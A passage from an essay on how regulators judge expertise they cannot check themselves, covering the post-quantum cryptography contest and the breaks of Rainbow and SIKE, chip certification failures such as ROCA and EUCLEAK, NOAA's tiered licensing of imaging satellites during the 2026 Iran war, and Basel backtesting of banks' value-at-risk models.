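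NIST published the first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It says that organisations "can and should" use them now. As of June 2026, NIST had still not published a standard for the fourth winner, Falcon, according to its *PQC Standardization Process* (2017). SecurityWeek reported a plan to release a draft standard for HQC in early 2026 and a final version in 2027. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the extra signature contest reached its third round in May 2026, with nine candidates. In October 2026, NIST published its report on moving from the old methods to the new ones.

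### The fall of Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of the last three signature candidates when Ward Beullens of IBM Research broke a version of it in early 2022. A Rainbow public key is a list of equations, and a valid signature is a solution to them. Solving them is easy for the key's owner, who knows their hidden structure, but should be infeasible for everyone else.

In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens attacked a version of Rainbow with 64 equations in 96 unknowns. The attacker guesses at random and uses the guess to derive extra, simpler equations, which leave a problem with only 31 unknowns. About one guess in 15 exposes part of the hidden structure, and the attacker can then find the rest quickly. Each guess took a laptop 3 hours and 32 minutes, so the whole attack would take about 53 hours on average.

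The weekend in the title is the time needed to break the smallest version from the second round. The Rainbow team had since enlarged that version slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new one would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That is still far too little for a signature scheme. The larger versions resisted the attack better.

Ding and Schmidt had proposed Rainbow 17 years earlier, in 2005, but Beullens notes that research on attacking it had more or less settled down after 2008, until the contest revived interest. During the second round, two of NIST's own researchers, Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone, showed that a known attack worked better than people had thought. In the third round, Beullens reduced the computation needed to attack the smallest version by a factor of about a million, and the Rainbow team argued that it still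 met NIST's requirements. There was also some rivalry, since Beullens had co-designed another candidate, LUOV, which Ding and colleagues had attacked in 2019.

SIKE, a method for key establishment, was one of the four candidates that NIST kept for the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Its small keys were attractive, and its basic design dated from 2011. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which applied because SIKE's users had to reveal extra points on their elliptic curves. Cryptographers had assumed these points were harmless. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

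The contest did what it was meant to do, since outsiders broke both Rainbow and SIKE in public, with attacks that other people could run, before either had become a standard. But it may also have come close to failing. NIST announced its winners little more than four months after the attack on Rainbow, and Beullens might have had his idea in November instead of February. The theorem used to break SIKE had been in print for the whole contest.

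On balance the contest succeeded in filtering out weak candidates, but surviving it is weaker evidence of safety than the number of years suggests. Two of the 15 third-round candidates were broken within six months of each other, after more than four years of public review. The winners' mathematics had generally received more attention, so they are probably less risky, but not risk-free. NIST seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its AES team decided against a backup cipher in 2000, but in 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC depends on different mathematics.

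### What the laboratories test

Laboratory certification starts from a finished product. The American standard FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, meaning any chip, device or software that does encryption. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must buy validated modules, so manufacturers have a strong reason to get a certificate.

The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory runs the module on set inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. It also examines the documentation, the module's start-up self-tests, the handling of keys and, at the higher of the four levels, the protection against tampering. It then reports to a joint American and Canadian government programme, whose reviewers can ask questions before they issue a certificate. Testing takes months, and in recent years the queue for government review has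 often extended the whole process to more than a year.

Comparing outputs with known answers is cheap and reliable, and NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES this way by 2020. The method works because AES has exactly one right output for each input and key. It cannot check whether a key is random, because a random key has no right answer to compare it with, and it can miss a chip that produces correct outputs but leaks secrets in some other way.

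Common Criteria is an international scheme whose top levels put more weight on attacking the product. The manufacturer states in writing what the product protects and against whom. A laboratory, again paid by the manufacturer, studies the design and tries to break the product. A public body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) or the French agency ANSSI, supervises the work and issues the certificate.

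Laboratories grade resistance to attack from 1 to 5. They score each attack they can think of by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it would take, and a product at level 5 should withstand any attack that scores below a high threshold. A full evaluation at that level can take a year or more. Thomas Roche, whose company NinjaLab tests the security of such chips, calls the process tedious and extremely slow. He also found the second of the two flaws described below.

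### ROCA: keys that were too predictable

An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes has the private key. Most software picks the primes more or less at random. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon was building every prime *p* from a formula, probably to save time:

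*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known number, the product of the first few dozen primes or more, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* contributes just 37 bits of randomness and *a* contributes another 62. That leaves 2⁹⁹ possible values for each prime, instead of something like 2²⁵⁶.

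The researchers knew so much of each prime's structure that they could adapt a method by Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, to find the rest. They estimated that breaking a key of the common 2048-bit length would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and 50 years on average. An attacker with 1,000 cores would need less than three weeks on average.

Since 2012 at the latest, the library had been in chips with both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 71,417 had a vulnerable key on their identity card. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

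The keys were the right length and worked normally, so ordinary use revealed no problem. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without access to the library's code. They collected a large number of keys from the cards and noticed that dividing them by small primes produced unevenly distributed remainders. A laboratory could have run the same test if anyone had thought of it.

They also blame the scoring system, which gives a product points if attackers would struggle to obtain its design. A manufacturer can therefore raise a product's score by keeping the code secret, but this also stops the people most likely to spot a mistake from examining it.

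### EUCLEAK: 14 years and some 80 evaluations

The other flaw was in the part of the same company's library that makes elliptic-curve signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. The chip has to compute the number's inverse, and Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the steps of this calculation took different amounts of time depending on the number.

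As a precaution, Infineon had the chip first multiply the secret number by a random one. But the random number was only 32 bits long, which left about four billion possibilities. Roche picked up the chip's electromagnetic signals with a probe held over it, worked out the product from the timings, and then recovered the secret number. He demonstrated the full attack on a smartcard and on a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites.

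An attacker needs access to the device for a few minutes, and the computing then takes about a day. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche stresses that a vulnerable key is still much safer than no key.

Roche writes in his abstract that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through "about 80 highest-level Common Criteria certification evaluations". The counts in his chart of Infineon's chip families add up to 77 evaluations, plus 27 smaller updates to existing certificates. "Highest-level" is slightly too strong, since he says elsewhere that the chips that check a computer's software at start-up were certified at level 4. The total is also correct only if all these chips had the flaw. Roche gives good evidence for this from two of the newer products, but Infineon neither confirmed nor denied it.

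These 77 searches were not independent. Many re-evaluated a chip that had already passed, and one design had seven certificates. If the first laboratory had no reason to suspect that calculation, the next one probably had none either. In that case each new certificate added little evidence, as with Goldman's agreeing experts.

The signature flaw lasted for seven years after ROCA embarrassed Infineon and its evaluators in 2017. That delay is harder to excuse, because ROCA had given them every reason to check the rest of the library carefully.

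### The laboratories' defence, and who pays them

Laboratories and certification bodies can fairly reply that a certificate was never a guarantee, and that they catch many ordinary faults before a product goes on sale. In an early NIST survey of results for 164 modules under FIPS 140, laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of them. The makers had to fix those flaws to get a certificate, and the public never heard about them. The errors that become known are the ones the laboratories missed, so ROCA and EUCLEAK make the laboratories look worse than they are.

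The second point is a better defence of FIPS 140, which mostly checks products against a list of requirements, than of the top level of Common Criteria. Products certified at that level are meant to resist skilled attackers with good equipment, and measuring a chip's signals is one of the standard attacks. Still, EUCLEAK was hard to find. Roche worked on it on and off for two years and at one stage gave up.

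Payment could also make laboratories lenient, because one that fails too many products or takes too long to test them may lose customers to a less strict competitor. But a laboratory caught being careless could lose its accreditation, and government reviewers read its reports. Neither paper offers evidence that a laboratory found one of these flaws and kept quiet, and an honest failure to notice the flaws is enough to explain both cases.

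Better evidence on payment comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. Misreporting a measurement is also a cruder failing than overlooking a flaw. Still, the results suggest that letting companies choose and pay their evaluators is a real problem, which a government could reduce without learning to build the systems being evaluated. Private evaluators of AI models face a version of this problem too.

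### When a competition can replace a laboratory

The AES contest depended on conditions that most products don't meet, such as public designs. NIST could insist on public designs because the entrants wanted the honour of winning more than they wanted royalties. Infineon's chips are commercial products whose code is a trade secret, so they don't meet this condition.

Open testing also requires capable people who have a reason to attack the system. A cryptographer who breaks a finalist in a famous competition quickly becomes well known. Few will spend two years attacking one company's signature code, and if most of the experts already work for that company, there may be hardly anyone else to ask.

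Open competitions also need time in which people are seriously trying to break the candidates. Rainbow's quiet decade after 2008 was very weak evidence that it was secure. NIST could wait years for a cipher it hoped to use for decades, but a manufacturer that releases a new chip every year or two cannot wait that long.

Outsiders can find flaws in a closed product, as both cases show, but they cannot easily confirm that the vendor has fixed them. Nemec and colleagues wrote that even certifiers received Infineon's RSA library without its source code. Roche says that the laboratories do see the source of the signature code. In July 2024 Infineon offered him a chip with the corrected library, but he declined to test it because, without the source code, he could not easily have told whether the company had done what it said. He left that to the laboratories.

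## Satellite imagery: licensing by what is already on the market

The encryption agencies tried to establish whether a product was secure. Judging how much harm a new sensor in orbit could do is similarly hard. Since 2020, the American office that licenses private imaging satellites has largely avoided that question by asking an easier one, whether anyone else already supplies the same pictures.

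The United States licenses these satellites because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what private companies do in space, and because an enemy could buy pictures of American troops, ships and bases. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires operators to get a licence from the Department of Commerce. The department gave the work to a small office in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is better known for weather forecasts. The office's staff can read a satellite's specifications and find out what competitors offer, but they rely on the Departments of Defense and State to tell them what an enemy could do with the pictures.

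### What the sensors can see

A camera's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres, a house takes up about one pixel. At half a metre, a car is about nine pixels long and four wide, which is enough to tell it from a lorry.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) also works at night and through cloud, because the satellite sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes. But with a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna 3 metres long, the radar beam widens by about 1 metre for every 100 it travels, so from 600 kilometres away it covers a patch 6 kilometres wide. To see finer detail, the operator combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path, as if one much longer antenna had received them all.

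The smallest detail a synthetic-aperture radar can separate along its direction of flight is about the wavelength times the distance to the target, divided by twice the length of flight path used. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a distance of 600 kilometres, a resolution of half a metre needs 0.03 × 600,000 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 18,000 metres of path, which a satellite covers in two or three seconds. Keeping the beam on the target for twice as long makes the picture twice as sharp in that direction.

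Officials can check figures like these against the design, but it is much harder to estimate how much a sharper picture would help somebody aim a missile.

### From one seller to hundreds

No private imaging satellites existed when Congress passed the 1992 law. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that encouraged American companies to build them, on condition that the government could order the companies to stop collecting or selling pictures of particular places in a crisis. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control, according to *Blind Spots*, a 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article on that year's restrictions. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, an approach that depended on there being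 only one seller.

In 1996, Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA determines how detailed those other pictures are. It kept the limit at 2 metres for years, then eased it to 0.4 metres in 2020 (Kruczek, 2026, *When Washington Closes the Shutter*), about eight years after a French company began selling half-metre pictures. Two Oxford archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, had pointed out in 2018 that the limit was out of date. They needed no secret information to do this, which is an advantage of a test based on availability. Officials still have to keep checking the market, however.

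Companies also complained about their ordinary licences. A review could take 120 days or more. Officials from several agencies settled the conditions in private, and an applicant might not see them until the licence arrived. The rules also had some odd effects. In March 2018 SpaceX cut off live video from one of its rockets just before it reached orbit, and blamed NOAA's restrictions.

Meanwhile, foreign competitors multiplied. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that replaced the old system, reports 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and more than 250 further foreign systems had been launched or planned. American radar companies could not sell images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24. Relaxing the limit to 0.24 would only have let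 American companies match their foreign competitors, and the next improvement would again have come from a foreign company.

In 2019, the Department of Commerce first proposed using a list of technical criteria to separate low-risk satellite systems from high-risk ones. Commenters replied that the criteria would put almost every commercial satellite in the high-risk group, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Several of them, along with the department's own advisory committee, suggested sorting satellites by whether their data were already available, and Commerce agreed.

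### The three tiers

The 2020 rule compares a proposed satellite's "unenhanced data", meaning its basic pictures before anyone analyses them, with what people can already obtain.

| Tier | Who else supplies much the same data | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside American licensing, usually a foreign one | Little beyond what the law requires, and no duty to obey shutter control |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Must obey shutter control; needs the owner's consent, and must give five days' notice, before taking detailed pictures of an object in orbit |
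| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 limits, plus possible temporary conditions |

Officials decide whether two sets of data are "substantially the same" by considering resolution, how often the satellite can photograph a place, which parts of the spectrum it records, and how much it can collect. NOAA says the test is whether one product is a market substitute for the other, not whether both pose the same security risk. Foreign data that a government gives away also count, and NOAA's example is Copernicus, the European Union's programme of Sentinel satellites.

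Suppose an American company applies to launch a radar satellite with a resolution of 0.15 metres when the best images on the market, all of them foreign, are at 0.24. The company says it will sell nothing finer than half a metre. Officials ignore that promise because the rule classifies satellites by what they can do. If they consider 0.15 metres a real advance, they put the satellite in Tier 3.

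Commerce has 60 days to decide on an application, and it must presume approval. It can refuse if it has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the law, but not because the satellite is too capable or too risky. The Defense Department can ask for a temporary condition, such as a ban on selling images with a resolution finer than 0.24 metres. Commerce discusses the wording with the company and checks that the condition is lawful.

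The condition normally runs for one year from the start of operations. The Defense Department can get two one-year extensions, but it must justify them. After three years, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more time, and neither may delegate that decision. If nobody requests an extension, the condition lapses and the company can sell its sharpest images.

Once it does so, the satellite drops to Tier 2, as does any American rival with the same capability. While the ban was in force, a rival would have gone into Tier 3 as well, because data that nobody may sell do not count as available. If a Finnish or Japanese company later offers comparable images, the satellite moves to Tier 1 and is no longer subject to shutter control. It stays there even if the foreign company goes out of business.

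The time limits led NOAA to lift 39 temporary conditions in July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. These included limits on radar images, on pictures of other objects in space and on how often a company could photograph the same place. The Defense Secretary asked to keep a few conditions, which restricted certain kinds of imaging over less than 1% of the Earth's surface. Within weeks Umbra, an American radar company, was offering images at a resolution of 0.16 metres.

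### What the test leaves out

NOAA calls the choice of tier "a quintessentially commercial question", and it suits the Department of Commerce. Officials and applicants can both look up what is on sale, and applicants may appeal against the result. A journalist or a competitor could repeat most of the work, but nobody outside the security agencies can repeat a classified assessment of what an enemy might learn from a picture.

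The time limits are also a sensible way for Commerce to handle experts it cannot check. When the Defense Department tells Commerce that a sensor is dangerous, Commerce is in much the same position as NIST was with the NSA. Under the old system, such a warning could lead to a permanent license condition, which the company had to persuade the government to remove. The 2020 rule lets Commerce accept the warning for a while without judging it, but the Defense Department must justify every renewal. After three years, a cabinet secretary has to spend time on the renewal request, which probably discourages weaker requests.

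But availability indicates whether a restriction on American companies would keep the pictures out of an enemy's hands, not how much harm the pictures could do. If a foreign company sells something dangerous, the rule frees American companies to sell it too. That is reasonable if the extra supplier makes no difference, and less so if it makes the pictures cheaper, faster or easier to get. The comparison takes account of speed and volume, but the test is whether the market would accept one service in place of another, and a crop insurer might accept a substitute that a missile crew would not.

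Under the rule, a satellite's tier also does not depend on what people can do with its images afterwards. A satellite cannot go into Tier 3 merely because someone could combine its data with other sources to produce something new. If software can find every warship in a batch of mediocre images, the danger comes from the software, which the licence does not cover.

A sceptic has grounds to suspect capture here, but not enough to establish it by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The industry disliked the proposed rule, the department adopted an approach that industry commenters had suggested, and the final rule's stated purpose is to keep American companies in the lead. To meet the standard, a critic would also have to show that the change hurt the public. The government had a strong argument, whoever thought of it first, that it could not restrain foreign satellites by restricting American ones.

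### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the following days, news organisations used commercial satellite images to report on damage to American bases and on a strike that killed 175 people at an elementary school. Many came from Planet Labs, a Californian company whose roughly 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day.

On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days, and it soon extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. On 4 April it told customers by email that it would withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, going back to about 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Planet wrote that the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". The Pentagon would not say whether it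 had made such a request, as TheWrap reported in *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

Vantor, Planet's largest American competitor, gave a different account, saying that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor was already limiting who could order or buy images of places where American forces were operating, under its own policy, which it said was years old. Either the government did not send the request to every company, or one of the two companies was mistaken.

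Nobody issued a shutter-control order. The licence for a Tier 1 satellite would not have allowed one, so a request was the obvious alternative. A request also suited the government because a formal order must cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and this restriction covered a whole region with no end date. The arrangement was voluntary, like the early access that AI companies give government testers, but the satellite companies were under some pressure because the American government is their main customer. Defence and intelligence work was also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

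The stated aim was to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite imagery. Iran also published its own pictures of the damage it had done, and the *Washington Post* used them to count 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) says the reporters located 128 of the Iranian images and checked 109 of them against free European ones.

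So the reasoning behind Tier 1 held up fairly well in Iran's case, because withholding American images did not leave it without satellite imagery. It more clearly hurt people who were trying to check what governments said about the war. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the accounts still conflict. A member of the *Post*'s team said that recent Planet images would have made their count more precise.

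Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, accepted that enemies should not be able to buy targeting pictures, but thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent that. He suspected that embarrassment explained the longer ban. A longer delay could also have a military purpose, because an old picture can still show whether a strike destroyed a radar or needs repeating. But Iran's own pictures already showed much of the damage. The agencies involved declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of a danger that would justify the longer ban.

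The war also weakened one assumption behind the 2020 rule, that the United States cannot control foreign supply. Washington asked the European Union on 26 May to hold back some of its Copernicus images, and in July all 27 foreign ministers agreed to a 24-hour delay for parts of the Middle East, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). NOAA had used these same free images as its example of available data. A one-day delay is mild, and the Europeans could have refused. Still, the availability test does not distinguish foreign suppliers who are allies and will listen to a request from those who are not.

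Planet restored its archive by early July. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported that the release included about 250,000 high-resolution pictures, going back to 9 March, and described a BBC analysis of the damage visible in them. Anyone could now check many of the claims made in the spring, though months late.

By the end of November, Planet was again limiting access to images of the Middle East at the US government's request. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) noted that the limits extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the images to assess harm to civilians.

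The House Intelligence Committee has meanwhile asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The aim is tighter control over what companies sell abroad, which would return much of the initiative to the security agencies. Kevin O'Connell, who headed Commerce's Office of Space Commerce when the 2020 rule came out, objected that China can easily supply pictures of the same places. The same objection had led to the 2020 rule.

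## Bank risk models: checking predictions against results

The Commerce Department can look at what other companies sell instead of judging how dangerous a satellite is. Bank supervisors can't do the same, because a bank's risk depends on what that bank holds. But a large bank forecasts its trading losses every working day, and by the next evening anyone with the figures can see whether the forecast was right. Alvin Goldman thought such track records might be the best evidence of expertise, and supervisors have used them since the late 1990s to decide how far to trust banks' own models.

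The models help determine how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts has $8 of capital, so it can lose $8 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators demand more capital for riskier assets. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. A bank therefore gains by making its assets look safe.

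### Derivatives and value at risk

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency, a share or a barrel of oil. Suppose a bank agrees to buy 100 million euros in three months at $1.10 each. The contract costs nothing to sign, but if the euro falls to $1.05, the bank loses $5 million. A bank that sells protection against a market crash collects a small fee in most years but has to pay out far more in a crash. Large banks hold many thousands of derivatives, some of which cancel each other out, and nobody can tell how much a bank could lose just by looking at the sums in the contracts or their current prices.

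Value at risk (VaR) reduces all this to one figure. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only about one trading day in a hundred. A common way to calculate it has three steps:

1. List everything the trading desks hold at the end of today.
2. Take the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, and work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of those days.
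3. Sort the 500 results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR, because five is 1% of 500.

Houben (2018) explains in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* that the other main method uses a formula with assumptions about how much prices vary and how closely they move together. With either method, the bank has to make choices, such as how many years of data to include and which minor risks to ignore. If it uses data only from calm years, its risk estimate will be low. It can also replace the model, as JPMorgan did in 2012 during a derivatives trade that lost it billions.

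### Why regulators accepted the banks' models

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on minimum standards for banks, which each country then writes into its own law. In April 1993 it proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Large banks disliked the idea because they already ran VaR models, which gave them credit for offsetting positions, and they did not want to maintain a cruder system just for their regulators. Two years later the Committee proposed letting them use their own models instead, in response to what it called "the industry's request", and it adopted the change in January 1996.

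Regulators had little choice but to rely on banks' own risk figures, though a skeptic might call this capture. Houben says they usually do so because the business is too complex for them to do the analysis themselves.

The Committee added safeguards. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day 99% VaR. If one day's results are independent of the next, a ten-day VaR is about √10, or 3.2, times the one-day figure. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million would have a ten-day VaR of about $32 million and need about $95 million of capital. The multiplier was a rough allowance for whatever the models missed, and a supervisor could apply it without knowing what they had missed.

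### The backtesting rule

The multiplier also depended on how well the model had performed. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), the Basel Committee told banks to count, every quarter, the days among the last 250 trading days when they had lost more than that day's VaR. Each such day is called an exception, and a correct 99% model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

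| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

The number of exceptions depends partly on luck, which the binomial formula quantifies. If the model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250, times 0.01ᵏ, times 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. For no exceptions, this is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five chances add up to 89.2%, so a correct model still has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions.

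Now suppose that the model is too optimistic and really covers only 98% of days. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 (and 0.99 with 0.98) gives 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7% for zero to four exceptions. The total is 43.9%, so this faulty model has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The Committee's figures for worse models are more reassuring:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
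|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

These small differences in coverage matter for capital. If daily results follow a bell curve, 99% of them are better than a loss of 2.33 standard deviations, and 97% are better than a loss of 1.88. A bank with 97% coverage is therefore reporting about a fifth less risk than it should.

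No single cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalising many good ones, so the Committee created the yellow zone. A bank that lands there should expect a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, which understands the model. If the bank finds that an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, the higher multiplier should apply. But the Committee did not want to penalise bad luck, such as unusually volatile markets. In the red zone, the increase is supposed to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

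### What the count can and cannot reveal

A supervisor can apply this rule without knowing how the model works or what a derivative is. The supervisor needs only two numbers a day, and the same test works for any bank and any method.

However, the bank supplies both numbers. Auditors check the accounts that include its trading profits, but the Committee warned that those profits can include fees for selling new products. Fees arrive steadily and can hide trading losses that would otherwise have counted as exceptions. Many large banks included these fees in their tests. The Committee also urged a cleaner comparison, using the profit or loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. The supervisor then has to trust the bank's calculation of that figure as well.

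The penalties are also mild. The Committee set the first increase in the multiplier, from 3 to 3.4, to bring a model with 98% coverage back to about the right amount of capital, so a bank caught at that level loses its gain but faces no further penalty. Suppose a bank's results follow a bell curve and it understates its VaR by 12%, which reduces coverage to 98%. Its multiplier would average 3.32, against 3.05 for an honest bank, but it would apply to a smaller VaR, so the bank's capital would still be about 4% lower than the honest bank's. And since the multiplier stops at 4, a bank that reported half its true risk would need only 4 × ½ = 2 times its true VaR, even in the red zone. The deterrent to serious cheating has to come from the supervisor's power to investigate and to ban the model, and using that power requires staff who can understand what the bank tells them.

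The test's bigger weakness is that it can miss rare disasters. A position that earns $100,000 on a normal day but has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $500 million loses about $400,000 a day on average. Yet its 99% VaR is zero, because it makes money on 99.9% of days, and it has a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of getting through a year without an exception. If the disaster happens, it counts as one exception, which leaves the bank in the green zone. The Committee did say that supervisors should worry more about losses far beyond the VaR, but the multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions.

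Bad days also come in clusters. A model built on a few quiet years will pass every test until markets become volatile, and then fail repeatedly within weeks. In 2008 some large banks had more than 20 exceptions, but by then the losses had made the problem obvious. When the pandemic disrupted markets in 2020, the European Union let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not come from a fault in the model. That may well have been fair to the banks, but it weakened the test when markets were at their worst.

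### What banks did with the freedom

In 2004 the Committee's Basel II agreement extended the use of internal models to loans. A bank could now estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and its required capital depended partly on that estimate. Track records are much less helpful here. If a bank predicts that 1% of its 1,000 loans will default, it should expect ten defaults, give or take about three. If the true rate is 1.5%, there will be 15 on average. A single year of results often can't distinguish the two rates, and in practice the problem is worse because defaults bunch together in recessions. A supervisor might need most of a decade to be confident that the estimates were too low.

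Germany introduced the new approach in 2007. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies its effects using the central bank's records of individual loans. Banks could choose between their own models and a standard method. Those that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so each bank had loans under both systems at the same time. This helps to separate the effect of the rules from differences between banks. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans made under the models needed less capital but defaulted more often, and the banks charged higher interest on them.

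The interest rates are the most damaging detail, because an honest forecasting error should have affected them too. It looks as if the people setting the rates knew about risks that the figures sent to the regulator left out. The under-reporting was also greater at banks that stood to gain more from it.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, looked at trading instead. They collected banks' VaR figures and exceptions by hand and compared them with each bank's equity. When a bank's equity fell, it had significantly more exceptions in the following quarter, which suggests that banks lowered their VaR figures when capital was scarce. In a first draft from 2014, they reported three times as many exceptions after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity, but the published abstract omits this figure.

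Turbulent markets could both reduce a bank's equity and cause exceptions, even if the bank reported its risk honestly. The researchers addressed this by using a jump, created by the Basel rules, in how much a bank can expect to gain by under-reporting, and the results still suggested that the incentive led banks to under-report. Under-reporting was worst at banks with large trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary for the World Economic Forum, describes the reported figures as "least informative precisely during periods when accurate risk measurement is most important". Sizova later found evidence of under-reporting in a larger hand-collected data set.

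Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a way to compare banks' risk estimates without knowing the true risk. Large American companies often borrow from a group of banks at once, and each bank makes its own estimate of the chance that the company will default. Since the borrower is the same, its riskiness can't explain why the estimates differ. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, and that the average default probability could differ by as much as one percentage point between banks' portfolios. The pattern was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess.

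A supervisor can compare banks' estimates even if it couldn't build any of the models, because it sees many banks' figures while each bank sees only its own. The comparison doesn't show which bank is right, and it can't detect a mistake they all make. But it would have given supervisors a reason to question the low estimates years before the defaults came in. Instead, researchers with access to official data did much of this work afterwards. The first versions of the German study appeared in 2014, seven years after the reform.

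### The case for models

Regulators should not necessarily scrap the models, because crude rules also create problems. Under the original Basel agreement of 1988, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to the safest company in the country as for a loan to one close to bankruptcy. The risky company pays more interest, so the rule rewarded lending to it. In a Cato Institute summary of their German study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig compare this to a flat tax and say that tying capital to actual risk removes the penalty for holding very safe assets. A model that understates every default rate by half a percentage point may still rank borrowers roughly in order of risk, which the 1988 rule did not do.

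The German results weaken this defence, since the loans with lower capital requirements defaulted more. A 2012 comparison by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England also weakens it. Among about 100 large banks, a simple ratio of capital to total assets at the end of 2006 predicted which would get into trouble better than the official risk-weighted measure did. But the comparison covers only one crisis, and banks will start to game a simple ratio too once regulators rely on it.

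I think the defence is much stronger for trading than for lending.

A standard formula is bad at measuring the risk of thousands of contracts that partly offset one another, and a trading model's predictions can be checked against a new result every day.

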